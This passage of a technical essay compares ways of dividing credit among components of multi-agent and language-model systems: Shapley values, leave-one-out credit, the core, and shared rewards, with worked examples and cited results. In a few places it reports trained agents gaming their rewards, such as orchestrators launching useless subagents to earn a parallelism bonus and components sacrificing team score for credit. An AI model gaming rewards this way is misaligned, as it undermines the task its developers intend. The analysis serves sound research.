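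The sampled payments still add up to v(N), because the rises in each order add up to v(N), but each payment is noisy. In every order, one component of the duplicate pair gets 1 and the other gets 0, so a component's average over five random orders has a standard deviation of about 0.22 around the true value of 0.5.

One can also estimate the Shapley value by sampling groups instead of orders. One first picks the size of the group, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random group of that size. If every group is instead equally likely from the start, the average marginal contribution approaches the Banzhaf index, which does not satisfy efficiency.

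### Results in games and simulated robots

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this kind of sampling to battles in StarCraft II. Like COMA, their method trains a critic to predict the team's future reward. To remove a unit from the team, they replace its action with a vector of zeros and run the critic again. At each time step, they sample five groups per unit and average that unit's contributions. The unit learns to predict this credit for each of its possible actions and, apart from some random exploration early in training, takes the action with the highest predicted credit. Because they sample separately for each unit, the credits add up only approximately.

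The table shows average win rates in percent, next to the best of six other methods and to COMA.

| Battle | Shapley credits | Best other method | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines on each side | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| 8 marines on each side | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 mixed units on each side | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| 9 mixed units on each side, including a colossus | 60 | 90 | 15 |
| 8 mixed units on each side | 90 | 80 | 3 |
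| 8 mixed units against 9 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

The Shapley method did best in the last two battles, where units have to shield each other. It did poorly in the battle with the colossus, a powerful unit that everyone should attack first. Li, Kuang and colleagues suggest that individual skill matters more there than cooperation.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the Shapley average. The method was also tested without the averaging, keeping only the comparison with the full team, but only in the first three battles and not in the harder ones, where the full method had its largest lead. Averaging helped in the two marine battles and gave no advantage in the third. SQDDPG, an earlier method based on the Shapley value, came last or nearly last in all six battles, so the way the value is estimated matters a great deal.

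In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine the Shapley value with a shared reward, a scheme they compare to a base salary plus a bonus. The theory splits half of the score equally among the components and the other half according to their Shapley values. In the algorithm, each component learns from the whole team's expected reward plus a term based on its Shapley credit for actions stored from earlier runs.

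They tested it on 21 tasks, including simulated robots with a separate controller for each group of joints, and pairs of robotic hands. It outperformed the other methods on all 21, over five training runs each. On three tasks they also tried one version with only the shared reward and another with only the Shapley credit, and both did worse. The comparison with the Shapley-only version doesn't isolate the effect of the Shapley value, because that version also used SQDDPG's more cumbersome way of estimating it. They attribute its worse results to inaccurate estimates and the burden of repeating them.

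When the scheme is used to allocate rewards, splitting half of the total equally can leave a component better off on its own. Suppose component 1 scores 1 alone and component 2 never adds anything. The Shapley value pays them 1 and 0, but the hybrid pays 0.75 and 0.25, so component 1 would earn more by leaving. This contradicts a theorem in the paper, which says the hybrid is in the core whenever the value function is supermodular, as this one is. In the proof, the size of the equal share changes with the subgroup under consideration, but the actual payments are fixed.

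Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether efficiency helps learning. They built one family of algorithms that follows all the Shapley axioms and another, based on the Banzhaf index, that drops efficiency. The tasks were chases and StarCraft battles in which the learners shared a team with units they did not control. The Shapley version usually did better during training, sometimes by a narrow margin. But when the learners were paired with new kinds of teammates after training, the Banzhaf version did as well or better in most cases. Efficiency may make a division of money fair without helping a learner, and may even hinder it.

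### Language-model teams

The best-known method for language models is SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy). *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces it for systems in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers carry them out with search tools. One model plays every role, with a different prompt for each. Each role's reward is a weighted sum of three parts: whether the final answer is right, how much the role contributed, and whether its tool calls worked.

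Despite its name, SHARP credits workers by leave-one-out differences rather than Shapley values. The paper gives the Shapley formula, notes that computing it would take too long, and defines a worker's credit as the score of the run minus its score with that worker masked out. The planner's credit is a constant times the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. No step averages over smaller groups, so two workers who find the same fact both get zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes what appears to be this method as Shapley sampling, with computation that grows combinatorially with team size, but SHARP's formula needs only one extra evaluation per worker.

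SHARP's results are therefore evidence about leave-one-out credit. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four sets of research questions, against 30.81 for MATPO, a planner-and-worker method with a shared reward. The largest gain was on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, where the score rose from 47.00 to 50.76. Crediting only the planner raised the MuSiQue score to 47.60, and crediting only the workers raised it to 48.00, so most of the gain appeared only when both were credited.

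The share of worker calls with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. That leaves about 83% with exactly zero credit. The paper suggests that many of these calls are redundant or neutral, but its formula does not distinguish useless calls from useful ones that another worker duplicated.

The planner's credit can also discourage useful backups. Suppose each worker finds a fact 80% of the time, and the planner can ask either one worker or two independent ones. With two, the team succeeds 96% of the time, but each worker makes the difference only 16% of the time, when it succeeds and the other fails. The average worker credit is 0.16, compared with 0.8 for a single worker. If the weight on the planner's credit is more than a quarter of the weight on the final answer, the planner gets a higher reward by asking only one worker,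 although the team then fails five times as often.

Yang and colleagues do propose true Shapley values for language-model teams, though they have not yet tested the idea. To score a group, they keep the original conversation up to the first turn of a missing component. From then on, the missing components produce a baseline output, such as an empty message, and the others write new messages. A judge then labels each of a component's messages +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it furthered that component's overall contribution. With k messages, a message labelled s receives the fraction

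1/k + λ(s − average label)

of the component's credit, where λ sets how much the labels matter. For example, a component with a credit of 0.6 and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1 would divide it into 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05 if λ is 0.25.

When the whole team fails, the Shapley values must add up to zero, so they give little guidance about what went wrong. For these runs, Yang and colleagues instead search for the first message that put the team off track and train the agent that wrote it to prefer a corrected version. Later attempts to repair the damage can still earn credit.

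Under the Shapley value, a component can earn credit by duplicating another's work, although proponents argue that it gains almost nothing by doing so. A component that does the whole job alone has a Shapley value of 1. If an exact copy joins, each receives 1/2, so the copy takes half of the credit without improving the score.

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the language-model agents have their own goals and negotiate payments with each other. In one game, an agent must pay 1 to pull a lever so that another can open a door and collect 10. Neither can gain alone, so both prefer to do nothing. Their joint gain is 9, and the Shapley value gives each 4.5, so the agent at the door pays 5.5 to the one at the lever. The leave-one-out rule would give each agent 9, a total of 18, when they have only 9 to share. Efficiency is essential here because the agents are dividing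 real payoffs.

For longer tasks, however, Hua and colleagues use a formula that keeps the Shapley weights but applies them all to the same difference, the full team's reward minus its reward without the agent. The weights add up to one, so the weighted average equals the leave-one-out value. In the lever game, that formula would credit each agent with 9.

### Credit for teams that never run

A Shapley value computed by removing components depends on how each component performs in groups that never run outside the calculation. A component can therefore raise its credit by performing better in those groups, even if the team that actually runs gets worse.

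Suppose component 1 can either write short notes that only its partner can use (behaviour a) or write a rough answer of its own (behaviour b). The partner alone scores 0.

| Behaviour of component 1 | Team score | Score of component 1 alone | Shapley pay to component 1 | Shapley pay to partner | Leave-one-out pay to component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

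With behaviour a, component 1 adds 0 to the team's score when it arrives first and 1 when it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. With behaviour b, it adds 0.6 when first and 0.8 when second, so its Shapley value is 0.7. Training on the Shapley value therefore leads it to choose behaviour b, which lowers the team's score from 1 to 0.8. Training on the leave-one-out rule or a shared reward would lead it to choose behaviour a.

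Efficiency makes this possible. Because payments always add up to the team score, a component can gain either by raising the score or by taking credit from the others. Switching to b lowers the team score by 0.2, but it raises component 1's payment by 0.2 and cuts its partner's by 0.4. Winner-take-all pay has the same flaw for the same reason. The full team gets even less weight in larger teams, because a component in a team of n arrives last in only 1/n of the orders. In a team of eight, seven eighths of the weight falls on smaller groups.

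Rewarding a component that can work alone has some merit, since its partner may sometimes fail. If the partner is missing in a fraction p of runs, behaviour a scores 1 − p on average and behaviour b scores 0.8 − 0.2p, so b is better once p exceeds a quarter. But the Shapley value in this example gives the two cases equal weight, as if the partner were missing half the time, whatever the true rate. A designer worried about failures can include them in training at a realistic rate and reward the resulting team score.

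The problem does not arise when a single learner collects all the credit, because there is no other learner to take credit from. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides an outcome among the successive actions of one agent and proves that this does not change the agent's best policy. The shares add up to the outcome minus a baseline.

Replacing missing components with a fixed default creates the same risk as deleting them, because the score still comes from a team that does not normally run. The StarCraft method and the proposal of Yang and colleagues both carry this risk. SHARP's worker credit avoids it because it is not a Shapley value. None of these papers measured how often the distortion changes what a component learns. Such changes may be rare if behaviour that helps the full team usually helps the smaller groups too.

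### A Shapley value built on resampling

Ben-Gal and Tong show that the fault lies in the removal, not in the averaging. With resampling, a component's contribution to any group is gradient-correct, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions, with weights that add up to one. Its expected update is therefore

Σ (weight of S) · (gradient of the team score) = gradient of the team score.

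In the example, suppose component 1 chooses a and b equally often and its partner always behaves the same way, so the team scores 0.9 on average. Whichever component arrives first, behaviour a earns 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 and behaviour b earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so component 1 learns a. Its solo scores of 0 and 0.6 are not used, because the partner is always present.

The result covers components that work in parallel without seeing each other's outputs, and Ben-Gal and Tong apply it to one stage of a system at a time. In a chain with one component per stage, each stage has no other components to average over, so a component's Shapley value is the expected score after its output minus the expected score before it.

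This reply removes the objection, but also most of the reason to prefer the Shapley value for training. Every resampled contribution gives the same average update as a shared reward, so the choice affects only the noise. A single group, chosen at random without regard to the component's output, would be enough to get that average. Ben-Gal and Tong also prove that the best baseline that uses all the other components' outputs is never noisier than the best one that uses only some of them. This favours a comparison with the full team over an average that includes smaller groups, although a badly estimated baseline can lose this advantage.

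The resampled version also can't be used to divide money, because its payments average to zero over many attempts. An operator who wants to divide the team's whole output needs the removal version, but those same numbers may not be safe for training.

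## The case for the core, a division no subgroup would reject

The Shapley value always divides the whole score, but it may give some components less than they could produce without the others. In the team with two retrievers and a reasoner, retriever A and the reasoner together receive 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, although they can score 1 by themselves. If they belonged to outside suppliers, those suppliers could drop retriever B and share the extra 1/6. The core contains only divisions that give no subgroup a reason to do this.

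### The inequalities that define the core

Write xᵢ for the payment to component i. A division is in the core if

Σ xᵢ over all components = v(N), and

Σ xᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S) for every subgroup S.

In the duplicate pair, each component can score 1 alone, so each must receive at least 1, but there is only 1 to share and the core is empty. In the complementary pair, neither component can achieve anything alone, so every split is in the core, even one that gives 1 to one component and 0 to the other. In the team with two retrievers, retriever A and the reasoner must together receive at least 1, which leaves nothing for retriever B. The same argument for retriever B and the reasoner leaves nothing for retriever A, so the only core division is (0, 0, 1). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the same game in its traditional form, a market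 where two people each own a left glove, a third owns the only right glove, and only a matched pair has value. The owner of the right glove receives everything.

The argument about the retrievers holds for any team. The components other than i can score v(N without i), so they must receive at least that much, and i can receive at most

v(N) − v(N without i).

No core division gives a component more than its marginal contribution, so a component whose leave-one-out value is zero receives nothing in the core either. Anyone who rejects the leave-one-out rule because it gives duplicates nothing has the same reason to reject the core.

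The bound also implies that the core is empty if the leave-one-out values add up to less than v(N), which takes only n + 1 runs to check. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) note in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* that when every group scores either 0 or 1, the core is non-empty exactly when some component is indispensable. A pass-or-fail system therefore has an empty core if it still passes whichever single component is removed.

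Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three components, any two of which can do a job worth 1. To be in the core, a division must give each pair at least 1. Adding the three conditions counts every payment twice, so the total would have to be at least 3/2, but it is only 1, and the core is empty. The Shapley value pays each component 1/3. If the components had separate owners, any two could leave and take 1/2 each, but the third could then win one of them back by offering it more than 1/2, and any other agreement could be broken by a better offer in the same way.

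### Divisions that come as close as possible

When the core is empty, one can allow each subgroup to fall short of its own score by some amount ε:

Σ xᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S) − ε.

The least core contains the divisions that satisfy these conditions with the smallest possible ε. In the duplicate pair, the smallest ε is 1/2 and each component receives 1/2. In the team that needs any two of three, ε is 1/3 and each receives 1/3. The team with two retrievers already has a core division, so ε is 0 and the retrievers still receive nothing. Two duplicates that would split the credit for doing the whole job therefore get none if the job also needs a reasoner with no backup.

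The least core can contain many divisions, as it does for the complementary pair. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), a paper on attribution, points out that using it in practice requires a further rule to pick one. Harris and colleagues pick the most equal division. Another choice is the nucleolus, which minimizes the largest shortfall of any subgroup, then the next largest, and so on.

Harris and colleagues want to pay the creators of web pages that a language model reads while answering a question. They define v(S) as the value of the answer the model would give using only the pages in S, and estimate it with a learned model or a language-model judge. Each additional page doubles the number of conditions, so their method starts with a few. It finds the best division under those conditions, uses a language model to look for an underpaid group, adds that group's condition and repeats.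 On a partly synthetic web-search task, this method needed about a tenth as many language-model calls as the alternatives.

Small errors in the estimates can greatly change the division. Suppose an answer needs all of the first ten pages out of twenty, and the judge wrongly believes that the last ten would also be enough. The judge is wrong about only roughly one group in a thousand, but the two halves now look like duplicates, so the smallest ε jumps from 0 to 1/2 and the last ten pages can receive half of the money. Harris and colleagues prove that the error in ε depends on which groups the judge gets wrong, so a low overall error rate does not guarantee an accurate ε.

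### The marginal contribution as the highest stable payment

Ausubel and Milgrom connect the core to the leave-one-out rule in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. In the auctions they study, each bidder's profit equals the amount its presence adds to the total value of the sale, and the seller keeps the rest. Their results carry over to a composite AI system if we treat its owner as the seller and its components as the bidders. The owner pays each component its marginal contribution and keeps the remainder, or covers the deficit. Components produce nothing without the owner, and an extra component never lowers the score, because the owner can ignore it.

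Under these assumptions, a component's marginal contribution is the most it can receive in the core. The earlier bound shows that it cannot receive more. It can receive this much under an allocation that gives component i its marginal contribution, the other components nothing, and the owner v(N without i). A group with the owner but without i can produce at most v(N without i), which the owner already has. A group with both the owner and i already receives v(N), so no group can gain by leaving.

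Each component can therefore reach its maximum in some core division, but they may not all be able to do so in the same division. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that the division paying every component its marginal contribution is in the core, for every team the owner might assemble, if and only if the components are substitutes.

To see why substitutes are enough, suppose the owner drops several components, saving their payments but losing the value they add, and then brings them back one at a time. Substitutes add more to a smaller group than to the full team, so each return raises the score by at least that component's payment. The value lost is therefore at least as large as the money saved, and the owner has no reason to drop them.

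Conversely, suppose that i and j are complements in some team T, meaning that i adds more when j is there. Paying both of them their marginal contributions counts some of their joint value twice. The owner and the remaining components are left with

v(T without i) + v(T without j) − v(T),

which is less than v(T without i and j). They would do better to drop both.

For example, suppose one retriever alone answers 60% of questions, another alone answers 50%, and together they answer 80%. Paying each retriever its marginal contribution gives them 0.3 and 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for the owner. The owner and the first retriever then hold 0.6, and the owner and the second hold 0.5. Neither pair would gain by leaving, because each already holds what it could produce on its own. Without an owner, the retrievers would have to receive at least 0.6 and 0.5 out of 0.8, so the core would be empty.

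The toy teams behave as the theorem predicts:

| Team | Leave-one-out payments | Left for the owner | Core with an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair | 0 and 0 | 1 | the owner receives 1 |
| Complementary pair | 1 and 1 | −1 | any three-way split of 1 |
| Two retrievers and a reasoner | 0, 0 and 1 | 0 | any split of 1 between the owner and the reasoner |

The owner of the complementary pair loses 1 and would do better shutting the system down. Ausubel and Milgrom show that whenever these payments fall outside the core, the owner receives less than in any core division. The third team contains complements, but its payments are stable because either retriever can replace the other. If one retriever is missing, the remaining two components form a complementary pair and the owner's share falls to −1. This is why the theorem refers to every team the owner might assemble.

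The payments can also be unstable when the owner loses no money. In one of Ausubel and Milgrom's auctions, a seller offers two radio licences. One bidder would pay $2 billion for both but nothing for one alone, and two others would each pay $2 billion for a single licence. Under the Vickrey rule, the two others each win a licence and pay nothing. The seller earns nothing, although the seller and the first bidder could have created $2 billion together.

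With an owner, the core is never empty, because the owner can always keep everything. Stability therefore stops the owner from overpaying but does not guarantee the components any pay. Ausubel and Milgrom defend the core as a standard of competition, arguing that if several brokers competed to hire the participants, the resulting wages would be exactly the core divisions. On this reading, the retrievers earn nothing because each can undercut the other.

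### The Shapley value when all components are complements

In a team of complements without an owner, the leave-one-out payments add up to at least v(N), and usually more. The Shapley value, by contrast, is always in the core of such a team. Game theorists call a team with a supermodular value function a convex game. Han, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Shapley Value-Based Reward Reallocation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a short version of the standard proof:

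1. Fix one order of arrival and pay each component the amount by which the score rises when it joins.
2. Take any subgroup S and imagine that its members arrive in the same order without anyone else. The rises in their score add up to v(S).
3. In the full order, each member of S joins a group that is at least as large. Because the components are complements, it adds at least as much there, so the members of S receive at least v(S) in total.
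4. The payments for this order are therefore in the core. An average of core divisions is also in the core, and the Shapley value is the average over all orders.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example of such a game, a warehouse team of three components. The first two each produce 10 alone and the third produces 4. The first two together produce 26, either of them with the third produces 16, and all three produce 36. The leave-one-out payments are 20, 20 and 10, a total of 50. The Shapley value pays 14.67, 14.67 and 6.67, a division in the core. The nucleolus pays 14.5, 14.5 and 7. Every subgroup receives at least 3 more than it could earn alone under the nucleolus, compared with at least 2.67 more under the Shapley value.

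An equal split is outside the core even here. It would give each component 12, so the first two would together receive 24, although they could produce 26 by themselves.

Han's team applied the Shapley value to autonomous vehicles that belong to different people, each of whom cares about their own journey, so the vehicles can refuse to cooperate. But the only convex game the paper identifies is one where a group's reward is the sum of its members' separate rewards. Each vehicle's Shapley value is then what it would earn alone, so the proof covers a case where nobody gains from joining a group.

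### SHAQ and stability over time

*SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) extends the convexity result to tasks with many steps. Its Markov core requires that, in every possible situation, each subgroup receives at least the best long-run reward it could obtain from that point without the others. The paper proves that a Shapley value defined for such tasks lies in the Markov core if the game is convex. The proof is the same as for a single decision, with the best achievable long-run rewards in place of v(S).

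Their definition of a convex game, as printed, is too weak for this result. It requires only that two groups with no members in common be worth at least as much merged as they are separately. The team with two retrievers and a reasoner meets that condition, because only one of two separate groups can contain the reasoner, but its Shapley value is outside the core. The proof uses full supermodularity, so the theorem holds under that stronger condition.

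The theory also assumes that a component has one best way of behaving, whichever group it joins. This excludes cases where a component could raise its Shapley value by becoming better at working alone and worse at working with its partner. Wang, Gu and colleagues accept that, under this assumption, the credits mainly divide the reward fairly and do not change what each component should do.

Their training algorithm, Shapley Q-learning, is less closely tied to the core than the theory is. It never measures what a subgroup could earn. It learns one value per component so that the values add up to the team's expected reward when all components act well, and it relies on a solution that gives them equal credit in that case. The warehouse example shows that equal credit can violate the core conditions in a convex game.

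In one test of SHAQ, eight predators hunted prey on a grid, and it took two of them at once to make a catch. SHAQ learned the task at every penalty the team tried for failed solo attempts. It also beat the other methods on all but one of the StarCraft maps in the main comparison. These results support SHAQ as a training method, but the experiments did not test whether its credits are stable.

### CORA and teams with an empty core

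In *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that real training tasks may not be convex and may have an empty core, so a method should not depend on convexity or a non-empty core. Their method, CORA, computes a version of the least core at every step of training.

CORA begins with the advantage of each subgroup C, written A_C. This is the expected return when the members of C take the actions they just tried and everyone else draws fresh actions from their usual behaviour, minus the team's usual return. It is a resampling measure, so no component ever goes missing. CORA then chooses credits Aᵢ that make ε as small as possible, subject to

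Σ Aᵢ over all components = A_N, and

Σ Aᵢ over the members of C ≥ A_C − ε for every subgroup C.

A small extra penalty on the variance of the credits favours more equal divisions when several are possible.

Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two components. Component 1's action is worth +5 on average when component 2 behaves as usual, and component 2's action is worth −5 when component 1 behaves as usual. In one attempt they take both actions together, and the result is −5. A shared reward gives each component −5 and so discourages component 1's good action. CORA requires A₁ ≥ 5 − ε, A₂ ≥ −5 − ε and A₁ + A₂ = −5. The smallest possible ε is 2.5, which gives credits of 2.5 and −7.5. Component 1 therefore learns to repeat its good action even though the attempt failed.

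The example is about a single attempt, and training averages over many. Suppose each component chooses between the action in the example and one alternative, equally often. The example's numbers then determine the other three results:

| Component 1's action | Component 2's action | Shared reward | CORA's credit to component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good action | bad action | −5 | 2.5 |
| good action | alternative | 15 | 7.5 |
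| alternative | bad action | −5 | −2.5 |
| alternative | alternative | −5 | −7.5 |

Component 1's good action earns 5 on average under both rules, and its alternative earns −5. The shared reward therefore teaches component 1 to choose the good action here, but with more noise, because that action earns anything from −5 to 15, compared with 2.5 to 7.5 under the other rule.

The two rules do not always agree on average, because CORA's credits depend on which conditions happen to bind. Suppose component 1 acts well or badly, component 2 chooses x or y, and all four combinations are equally likely:

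| Component 1 | Component 2 | Team's advantage | CORA's credit to component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts well | x | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| acts badly | x | −6.1 | −0.6 |
| acts well | y | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| acts badly | y | −3.9 | 0.1 |

The team does slightly better on average when component 2 chooses y (+0.1 against −0.1), but CORA gives x an average credit of +0.15 and y an average of −0.15. The signal is therefore not gradient-correct. The error helps here because the best combination includes x, and a shared reward would favour x only once component 1 acted well more than 55% of the time. Ji and colleagues intend CORA to protect promising combinations that the team has not yet learned to complete, but the conditions do not guarantee that its departures from the gradient will help.

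They prove that one small learning step raises the log-probability of a subgroup's actions by at least the step size times (A_C − ε), minus a term that shrinks with the square of the step size. For updates that limit how much behaviour can change, which are closer to those CORA uses in practice, the guarantee weakens to A_C − (1 + |C|)ε, where |C| is the number of components in C. In the two-component example, this is 5 − 2 × 2.5 = 0 for component 1, so the result does not guarantee any improvement. Both results concern the probability of particular actions and do not guarantee a higher team score.

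Checking every subgroup soon takes too much computation as components are added, so CORA samples about half of them. In a test with five components and 30 subgroups, larger samples generally helped, especially early in training, but samples of 10 or 15 subgroups remained competitive.

Ji and colleagues tested CORA on small matrix games, simulated robots, StarCraft battles and football, with five or eight training runs per setting. It came first on four of the five simulated-robot tasks and slightly behind HAPPO, which updates components one after another, on the fifth. On all five StarCraft maps, it learned faster and won more often than HAPPO and MAPPO. MAPPO gives every component the same advantage, and HAPPO also starts from a shared one. The StarCraft results therefore show that CORA improves on shared credit, but not whether it improves on the Shapley value or leave-one-out credit.

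### What leaving means when one owner trains every component

The core conditions describe what subgroups could earn if they left, but no component can leave in CORA or SHAQ. One developer trains all the components, and a subgroup has no outside earnings to compare with its credit. Wang, Gu and colleagues write that no agent has an incentive to deviate from the full team, but the software gives agents no way to leave it. A component in training can only change its behaviour, and it benefits only if the change raises its reward.

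A core division can reward a component for lowering the team's score. In the earlier example, a component can either write notes for its partner, for a team score of 1, or write a rough answer of its own, for a team score of 0.8 and a solo score of 0.6. Its partner scores 0 alone. If the component writes notes, its share in the core can be anything from 0 to 1. If it writes its own answer, its share must be between 0.6 and 0.8. A rule that picks the middle of each range gives it 0.5 for the notes and 0.7 for the answer, so the rule trains it to write the answer, even though the notes produce a higher team score. The Shapley value gives the same shares, and both divisions are in the core.

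Garrido-Merchán therefore describes the core as "a diagnostic rather than a constraint" for a system with one owner, and recommends the Shapley value as the learning signal because it always exists and changes smoothly with v. These are advantages over the core, but the notes example shows that a removal-based Shapley value can still be unsafe for training. An empty core indicates that different groups can do much of the same work, so their claims add up to more than the system produces. The owner still has to decide whether to remove the overlap or keep it as insurance.

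For separately owned components, the core describes a real bargaining problem. A search company and a model provider might be able to leave an operator's system and launch a rival product, and they have a reason to do so if their share is less than the rival would earn. It is difficult to decide what they could take with them. If two interchangeable suppliers can each serve the customers alone, they form a duplicate pair without an owner, and no division is stable. If the operator instead controls access to the customers, neither supplier can earn anything by leaving, and the only stable division gives everything to the operator.

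## The case for giving every component the same team reward

A shared reward gives every component the whole team score. The designer does not have to decide what "without this component" means, run the system with parts missing, or choose among several stable ways to divide the reward. The shared reward also already gives the correct gradient, and subtracting a contribution baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Ben-Gal and Tong conclude that contribution signals can improve training only by reducing noise.

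This argument applies only to training. If an operator paid the full team reward to the supplier of each of nine components, it would pay out nine times the value of what the system produces.

### An organisation trained on one number

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies with different instructions. They share files and a message board. Every token they write receives the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with gains on 12 of them.

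After training, the organisation with eight specialists beat a single copy on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. On a set of olympiad proofs, the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but organisations did not help with coding. A single copy that wrote as many tokens as the organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain but took about three times as long.

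Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with individual credit, so their results show that a shared reward can be enough, not that it is best. Their agents also share one set of weights, which is trained on all the agents' experience at once. Each update averaged over a large batch, at first 200 groups of 16 attempts and later up to 900 groups, which reduces noise under any credit rule. They also added a penalty for leaving specialist posts unfilled and a deadline, because a shared reward alone gives agents no reason to work in parallel if one agent can reach the same score slowly. Moonshot AI took the opposite approach with Kimi K2.5, training only the orchestrator and freezing its subagents, partly because it was unclear how to assign credit among them.

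### Other components' luck

The main objection to a shared reward is that other components add noise to it. If a router submits one of nine answers at random, for example, a component's own answer determines the score on only one attempt in nine. Long tasks make the problem worse. According to Zhang's survey, a single agent's attempt at a task with many tool calls often exceeds 100,000 tokens, and one wrong call near the start can cause dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty.

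*Recursive Collective Intelligence* reports a task on which a shared reward did badly. Groups of four or eight small models searched documents for pairs of contradictory statements. The team score in training was the group's F1, which combines precision (the percentage of reported pairs that were right) with the percentage of real contradictions found. The table gives results on new documents after 40 training steps.

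| Training | Precision, four members | F1, four members | Precision, eight members | F1, eight members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 10.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Shared reward | 15.3 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 15.9 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

Low precision is not in itself a fault here, because the paper proves that an extra claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For the untrained group of four, that threshold is about 5%, so even claims that are probably wrong can be worth reporting. But with eight members, training on the shared reward lowered F1. Noise is a plausible cause, although the experiment did not measure it. The experiment also did not compare the shared reward with the Shapley value alone, because the Shapley credit included the team score with a weight of one quarter and passed half of each member's positive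 share to the members whose messages that member cited.

### Free riding and lazy agents

A second objection is that a shared reward encourages free riding, where one subagent contributes almost nothing and receives the same credit as the rest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists this among the recurring failures of language-model teams.

In economics, people free ride because they do all of their own work but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a team has five components, and one of them could raise the team score by 0.2 by doing extra work, for which it would be charged 0.05 for computing. If the five split the score equally, the component gains 0.04 from the work and loses 0.05, so it does better to stay idle. If each component instead receives the whole team score as its reward, it gains the full 0.2 and does better to work.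 If the designer doesn't charge for effort, the component saves nothing by staying idle.

Trained components can still become idle. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, which trains a planner and a reasoner to take turns on maths problems. One model plays both roles, and every turn receives credit based on the final answer. After training, the reasoner often sent back blank messages or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each message's influence, the team blocked the model's attention to it and recorded how much predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both roles had substantial influence. Afterwards, the reasoner's was much smaller than the planner's, and accuracy on MATH500 had fallen from 75.0% to 74.4%. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoner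 still had less influence than before training.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the update formula, which divides the credit for each attempt by its number of turns. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second. The model therefore learns more strongly from choices that end the conversation early, and lazy conversations were shorter early in training. They also say that short failures receive a lighter penalty, but the formula implies a heavier one, so the bias towards short conversations can come only from successes. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

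Leave-one-out credit has the same average gradient as a shared reward, so it is not an obvious cure for inactive components. If the planner can already solve every problem alone, the reasoner's work cannot raise the team score, and no signal with that average gradient will teach it to work harder. Designers who want every component to be active have to reward activity itself, as the penalty for unfilled posts does. But such rewards can be gamed, and *Orchestration Traces* describes orchestrators that earn a bonus for parallel work by launching subagents that do nothing useful.

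*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a paper on teams that carry out online research, keeps the shared reward but filters it using a judge model's rating of each subagent's report. Subagents with helpful reports are not penalized when the team fails, and those with harmful reports get no credit when it succeeds. The method needs no reruns, but the filter depends on the subagent's own output, so training may not follow the gradient of the team reward. Suppose the judge rates a certain style of report as helpful, and the team succeeds half the time when a subagent uses it, the same as its usual rate. Without the filter, the subagent's credit is +0.5 when the team succeeds and −0.5 when it fails, which averages zero. If the filter replaces the −0.5 with zero, the average becomes +0.25, and the subagent learns to use the style even though it doesn't help the team.

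### Three sources of noise

Ben-Gal and Tong work out exactly when a contribution signal is less noisy than a shared reward. They write the signal for component i as

X = ḡ − β + ζ.

Here ḡ is the team's expected score given what every component wrote. The baseline β may depend on the other components' outputs but not on i's own. The last term, ζ, is random error that averages zero, such as the luck of the router's draw. The variance of the component's update is then

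irreducible part + E[w̄(β − B*)²] + E[wζ²],

where w measures how strongly i's output moves its parameters (the squared length of ∇log π), w̄ is the average of w for the question, and B* is the best possible baseline. No choice of baseline affects the first term. The second, the baseline mismatch, grows as β moves away from B*. The third is the noise from the router and from any errors in estimating the contribution.

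A shared reward has β = 0, and its only noise is the router's draw. A contribution signal is less noisy exactly when its mismatch and noise add up to less than the shared reward's.

For example, take the earlier router that submits component 1's answer with probability 0.8, and suppose that each of the two components is right half the time, independently of the other. If w is always 1, the irreducible part for component 1 is zero, and the other terms are as follows.

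| Signal for component 1 | Baseline mismatch | Noise | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Team score minus its average of 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Team score minus the score without component 1 (removal) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
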